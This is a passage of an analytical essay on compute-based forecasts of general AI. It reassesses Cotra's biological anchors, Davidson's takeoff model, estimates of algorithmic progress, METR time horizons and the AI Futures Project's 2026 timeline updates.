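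The size of the error is easiest to see in effective compute. Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy now calls itself, defines this as physical compute multiplied by the gain from better software. Growing by twelve orders of magnitude takes 12/log10(g) years if effective compute grows by a factor of g each year:

| Growth per year | Where the rate comes from | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4× | Cotra's assumptions from 2025 on | 32 |
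| 3.6× | Alexander's figure for what Cotra and Davidson expected | 22 |
| 10.7× | Measured growth, according to Alexander | 12 |

The middle row needs some caution because Alexander uses 3.6× both for the total growth that Cotra and Davidson expected and for the measured growth in physical compute alone. As a measure of physical compute, 3.6× fits his other figures, since 3.6 times 3.0 is about 10.7. It fits less well as the expected total, since Cotra's own assumptions multiply to about 2.4× and Crox gives about 2.5× for Davidson's model. The higher figure may include the much faster rise in spending that Cotra expected before 2025. With either expected rate, the measured growth cuts the wait by ten to twenty years.

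Alexander adds that correcting the rate of algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to current expectations, but this holds only if one also removes Cotra's limit on how far algorithms could improve. In the simplified calculation, algorithms reach their thousandfold limit in about 2040. At 3× a year they would reach it in 2026, but the developer would not have the necessary hardware and money until 2044. Without the limit, the forecast date moves to about 2032, by which time algorithms would have improved more than 700,000-fold. Cotra's error was therefore in both the rate of algorithmic progress and its limit.

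Alexander also attributes more of the change to the growth rates than Crox's results support. In Davidson's model, the measured rates alone moved full automation of the economy from about 2040 to late 2034. Crox also lowered the requirement from 10^36 to 2×10^32 FLOP, reasoning that the models of 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks. Both changes together gave 2028, and Crox's final average, which allows for slower growth in spending, was 2030. About half of the shift therefore came from a new estimate of the requirement, which the anchors were supposed to supply.

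Alexander thinks the anchors held up reasonably well. He argues that the highest and lowest roughly cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one, a brain with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the result. He also thinks the shortest horizon has been ruled out, because by early 2026 models could already do tasks that take people hours but had not become transformative.

That last argument conflates Cotra's horizon, which is the length of the examples a model learns from, with the length of the tasks a model can complete, which is what the later measurements give. Language models learn most of what they know by predicting the next word, which has a very short horizon in Cotra's sense. Karnofsky had pointed out that a model trained to write one good sentence at a time might produce a whole essay that way. If models trained mainly on short examples can do tasks that take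 hours, that is evidence for the smaller requirements.

### The case against crediting the method

A reply on the forum LessWrong argued that Alexander had been too kind. Rough estimates work when each guess is off by about a factor of two, because the errors partly cancel, but they fail when the estimator has no idea about one of the quantities. Averaging several anchors helps if they are noisy measurements of the same thing, but averaging six guesses unrelated to the true requirement doesn't make them informative. The author thought that an anchor based mostly on worms should have made Cotra doubt the process that produced the others.

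The reply also disputed Alexander's view that the method had not changed. From 2024, developers greatly improved models by letting them compute for longer on each question. GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Cotra's model had no term for gains from longer computation on each question. A commenter answered that such computation soon costs more than hiring a person, so it could not replace growth in training for long.

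Another exchange concerned how easily the model could produce other dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster with much shorter timelines, recalled that soon after Cotra's spreadsheet came out, he set each parameter to the value he believed and got a median of around 2030. He considered this a success for the framework, but Yudkowsky took it as evidence that people chose a date by intuition and then looked for parameters to match. Kokotajlo replied that working through the model had changed his intuitions.

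The model has so many free choices that both accounts fit it, and the outcome so far doesn't show which is right. Alexander's main evidence that 2052 is wrong is that informed people now expect an earlier date, and some of them, including Kokotajlo, got their dates from a version of Cotra's framework. The growth rates are firmer evidence because researchers measured them. They show that effective compute grew much faster than Cotra assumed, but not how much of it a transformative model needs.

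### Brain estimates and counts of Go positions

Cotra's model resembles the Go forecasts in structure. The 1997 calculation of a year and a half per move also started from a fixed amount of work, and neither it nor Hearn's 2008 calculation accounted for better methods. Cotra did account for better algorithms but underestimated how much they would improve. This was a milder form of the same mistake, and it also pushed her forecast date later.

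The count of 10^170 legal Go positions measures the work of listing them all, which no strong player has ever done, so it doesn't show how much computation is enough to play well. A brain estimate, by contrast, is based on a physical system that does the task. If a person can learn to do research with 10^24 FLOP of brain activity, then at least one design exists that needs no more than that, although engineers may not know how to build it.

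Go offers a rough test of the lifetime anchor. If the brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second, a professional who has studied for 20,000 hours has used about 7×10^22 FLOP. KataGo's 2019 training run took 1.4 GPU-years on chips that could perform roughly 10^14 FLOP per second, so it used at most about 4×10^21 FLOP. The brain-based estimate is too high by a factor of about 16, while an estimate that counts one operation for each Go position is too high by a factor of about 10^148.

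This is a single case, chosen with hindsight, and KataGo's author could build on AlphaZero's design. It also counts against Cotra's adjustments. Multiplying the Go professional's figure by 10,000, as she did for the lifetime anchor, would have given an estimate more than 100,000 times too high.

Of the six anchors, the evolution anchor is the most like a count of Go positions. It measures a blind search through possible animals, which no engineer would copy, just as no Go player lists every position. Cotra gave it only 10% of the weight, and it affects the chance of general AI by 2100 much more than by 2040.

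The analogy also fails on what people could know in advance. Forecasters in the 1990s already had a sound count of Go positions, but it did not help anyone predict AlphaGo. Cotra's anchors span thirteen orders of magnitude, from 10^28 to 10^41 FLOP, and any one of them would matter a great deal if it were right. Crossing that range takes 34 years at 2.4× growth a year but less than 13 at 10.7×, so an error in the compute requirement now moves the forecast date much less than it seemed to in 2020.

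## Compute-based forecasts of general AI since 2023

Cotra assumed that algorithms would improve at a fixed yearly rate up to a limit, and set both the rate and the limit too low. Later forecasters have tried to correct this by letting the rate rise as AI takes over more of the research, or by starting from what AI models can already do instead of from the size of a brain.

### AI that speeds up its own development

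Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, took the first approach in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). Like Cotra, he began with the compute required for an AI that could do all the cognitive work people do, which he put at 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. He assumed that an AI able to do a fifth of that work would need about 10,000 times less. Between those two points in his model, AI does a growing share of the research on chips and algorithms. Faster research raises effective compute, which lets AI do still more of it, and companies invest more as AI becomes more useful.

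The feedback shortens the predicted time considerably. Crox's report card gives a growth rate of 2.5× a year for Davidson's model. At that rate, a 10,000-fold increase would take ten years, whereas Davidson's median was about three years.

Whether the feedback keeps accelerating depends on how quickly new improvements become harder to find. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter explains the usual measure, a number r such that doubling all the research done so far multiplies the efficiency of algorithms by 2^r. Suppose that AI does all the research and that its research output doubles whenever efficiency doubles. If r is 2, each doubling of efficiency takes 71% as long as the one before, so progress keeps accelerating. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so progress slows down.

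Some published estimates of r are above 1 and others are below it. Some were calculated by assuming that efficiency has been improving 3× a year, and a faster rate would raise those estimates.

### How fast algorithms improve

The 3× figure comes from Ho and colleagues, who estimated in 2024 how fast language models' training compute for a given performance was falling. Their 95% interval ran from 1.5× to 64× a year. According to the essay, the main estimates from 2025 range from 3× to 20×, also with very wide intervals.

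Estimates of algorithmic progress require each model's training compute, capability and release date. Companies often keep training compute secret, and benchmarks soon become too easy to measure capability. Comparing individual models can also give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, in a year.

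The essay's author guesses 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2× and 50×. In 2020, the largest training runs used twelve orders of magnitude less compute than Cotra's middle estimate. Combined with 3.6× annual growth in physical compute, these rates would close a gap of that size in 14 years at 2×, just under 8 years at 10× and a little over 5 years at 50×.

A rate of 10× a year is hard to reconcile with what researchers changed. It would imply a gain of about a million between OpenAI's GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart, yet their designs are fairly similar. The essay offers two explanations, but its author isn't sure they account for the whole gain.

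One explanation is better data. Developers now filter their training text heavily and add text written by other models. They can also train a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities and took 3% of the compute to train. But estimates usually leave out the compute someone else used to train the larger model, so they overstate the reduction.

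The other is that some improvements help mainly at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compared an older type of network, the LSTM, with the transformer, the type behind today's language models. A transformer trained with 10^15 FLOP did as well as an LSTM trained with 6.3 times as much, and at 3×10^16 FLOP the advantage was 26-fold. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold (those two points alone would give about 14,000-fold). Most of the gain came from the transformer itself and from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. None of the experiments went beyond 10^18 FLOP, so the 20,000-fold figure is extrapolated over five orders of magnitude.

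If this is right, gains from algorithms depend partly on hardware and spending, though Cotra multiplied the three as separate terms. In the two measurements above, ten times as much compute multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 2.6. With physical compute growing 3.6× a year, the advantage would grow about 1.7× a year even without new algorithms. It would stop growing when training runs did. The essay's author therefore now thinks a runaway in AI research without more hardware is less likely, although better data might still make one possible.

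### Easy targets and hard ones

A fixed, easy target, like the AlexNet standard behind Cotra's rate, can mislead. Suppose an old method and a new one start with the same score on a test, and each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points to the old method's score and 15 to the new one's.

| Score | Compute, old method | Compute, new method | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10^3 | 10^2 | 10× |
| 60 | 10^6 | 10^4 | 100× |
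| 90 | 10^9 | 10^6 | 1,000× |

A researcher who fixed the target at 30 would measure a tenfold saving, but the same invention would give developers working at 90 a thousandfold saving. An earlier Epoch AI study of a hundred image-recognition models found that the measured rate of progress can vary by around a factor of ten between an easy threshold and a hard one. Early models can reach an easy threshold with some extra compute, so better algorithms seem to add little. They may never reach a hard threshold, in which case nearly all the progress is attributed to algorithms, as in chess at the 2015 standard of play.

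### Task length instead of brain size

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for software tasks that the model completes half the time. According to the essay *METR Time Horizons*, the horizon doubled every seven months in METR's original estimate, but about every 3.5 months among more recent models, a roughly tenfold increase each year.

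The AI Futures Project, which published the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, used this measure in its forecasting model. The model's first milestone is an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecaster chooses the time horizon such an AI would need, then works out the effective compute needed to reach it. Effective compute grows through larger training runs and through research, and AI does more of the research as it improves. The model keeps Davidson's feedback but bases the compute requirement on measured performance instead of the brain.

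The AI Futures Project acknowledged in August 2026 that this replacement has problems of its own. Nobody knows which time horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid 2028. If the time horizon doubles every 3.5 months, requiring one year of work instead of three would bring such a date forward by five or six months.

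The group now prefers to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. The simplest version assumes that the excess of the speed-up over 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates in August were that AI made coding twice as fast, that the excess doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20. On those estimates, the excess would grow from 1 to 19 in 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, reaching 19 in about May 2028. If the current speed-up were only 1.04, which Kokotajlo considers something like a lower bound, the date would be spring 2030.

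Compute doesn't appear in this simple version, although it still drives growth in the full model. A third version extrapolates the leading company's revenue. All three gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for confidence. But the same few people chose the inputs for each, and they say they may have unconsciously leaned towards views they already held.

### How the 2025 predictions turned out

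In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's quantitative predictions with events and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gave 75%, but seven were about compute, so they preferred to average by category. They later revised the overall figure to about 75%, and the group's August update put it at 70% to 90%.

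A critic at the blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction. By the forecasters' own estimate, the speed-up of AI research had reached only 17% of its predicted value. One of the forecasters replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. The 17% is more worrying than the 65% because the scenario's later events depend on AI speeding up research. It also partly reflects a corrected starting point, since the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began.

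Cotra, who now works at METR, erred in the other direction. In January 2026 the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, and she predicted it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that a model released soon afterwards had a measured horizon of about 12 hours, and that by early March her forecast already looked much too low.

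### The forecasts of November 2026

On 5 November METR published the results of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's internal models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, on a score that combines many tests. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times under other assumptions about how hard the tests were. METR concluded that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and guessed that AI's own contribution accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

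Taking 80% of the extra 0.9 gives a speed-up from AI of about 1.7. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even under the most aggressive version of their model, less than three months old, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been under 4%. Unless companies deliberately slow down, all of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Before the update, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given even odds of this happening before 2029. The group's estimates of the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

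| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's work that AI does | late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that staff report | mid-2028 |

These dates agree more closely than their evidence justifies, since all four rely heavily on data from one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how well that evidence supports the conclusions.

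Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that compute may explain more of the acceleration than METR's report suggests. METR ruled out training compute as a major cause, but not the compute that researchers use for experiments. Under one model, doubling the usual growth rate of experimental compute would have made progress 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI. A company has good reason to give more compute to researchers who have become more productive, so the two causes probably grew together, as hardware and methods did in Go.

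Tadepalli also doubts the reported speed-ups. In his calculation, if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their colleagues to keep the latest AI rather than go back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts this into a speed-up of about 1.3. The two companies may differ, but the gap between 1.3 and 7 shows that the speed-up is a very uncertain input.

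### What part compute plays in other forecasts

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also changed his mind that month. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. His main new evidence came from mathematics, where AI went from failing at high-school competitions to solving a Millennium Prize problem in about two years.

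Patel admits that AI has done better at proving things than at asking important questions. He argues that this matters less in AI research, where a company mainly wants to know whether a change improves its models and can test it. In his argument, compute is needed to run large numbers of persistent AI researchers and their experiments, but no particular amount of it serves as a threshold. The forecast assumes that neither the researchers nor the experiments become a bottleneck.

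Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, sees compute as the main point of disagreement. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion with Kokotajlo hosted by Patel (2026), Erdil gave a 10% to 20% chance that within three years AI would improve itself by many orders of magnitude on a fixed pool of compute and data. Kokotajlo put this above 50%. Erdil's median for the full automation of work is 2040, but his distribution is very wide, and he gives about a 20% chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. The two men disagree less about the next three years than their medians suggest.

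In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor instead expect human and organisational change to set the pace of AI's effects, and they are sceptical of fast routes to superintelligence. On this view, more compute would bring capabilities sooner but do little to help institutions adapt to them faster. Computer Go can't test this view, because a program could play a match as soon as it was strong enough, without waiting for institutions to adapt.

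Progress also depends on the kind of task. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, presents new METR results on skills that matter for AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI models designed new evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, although they kept improving on checkable tasks. Kapoor said he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

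### Extrapolating without a rating

Yamashita's 2011 forecast for Go, which came within a year of the right date, extended a trend in playing strength. Go had ratings based on wins and losses, and the target was known to be an even game with a top professional. Time horizons are the nearest equivalent for general AI, but they differ from Go ratings in several ways.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 on the time-horizon scale is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Progress through the easier range will look faster than it is.

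The result also depends on which tasks are chosen. When METR (2026) updated its task pool, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raises yearly growth from about 10-fold to 17-fold. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are about 20 times as long on easy-to-check programming tasks as on METR's tasks, but only a half to a third as long on typical work inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds a much larger shortfall. At an 80% success rate, extrapolations of METR's measure were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI reported for its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. At 3.5 months per doubling, a factor of 33 equals about a year and a half of growth.

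Tests of this kind also measure little once a model completes nearly every task, whereas a Go program that beats everyone can still play a stronger program. METR (2026) reports that most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less. The 12-hour estimate in early 2026 had a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, a range equivalent to about a year of progress at the recent rate.

The missing endpoint matters most. The next table extends the trend from a 12-hour horizon in early 2026 and shows when it would reach longer horizons, counting 2,000 hours as a year of work.

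| Horizon needed | Doubling every 3.5 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One month of work | 2027 | 2028 |
| One year | 2028 | 2030 |
| Three years | 2028 | 2031 |
| A hundred years | 2030 | 2034 |

The trend gives dates from 2027 to 2034, and the measurements don't show which row is right. Extrapolation is more reliable when it predicts the measurement itself about a year ahead, but even then Cotra's forecast proved too low within weeks.

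OpenAI's question to its researchers suggests measuring progress by the share of colleagues they would give up to keep their AI, which has a clearer endpoint because it can't exceed 100%. The AI Futures Project similarly defines its milestones by what a company would give up to keep its AI. So far the answers are opinions about a hypothetical trade, and OpenAI asked about losing the latest models rather than all AI.
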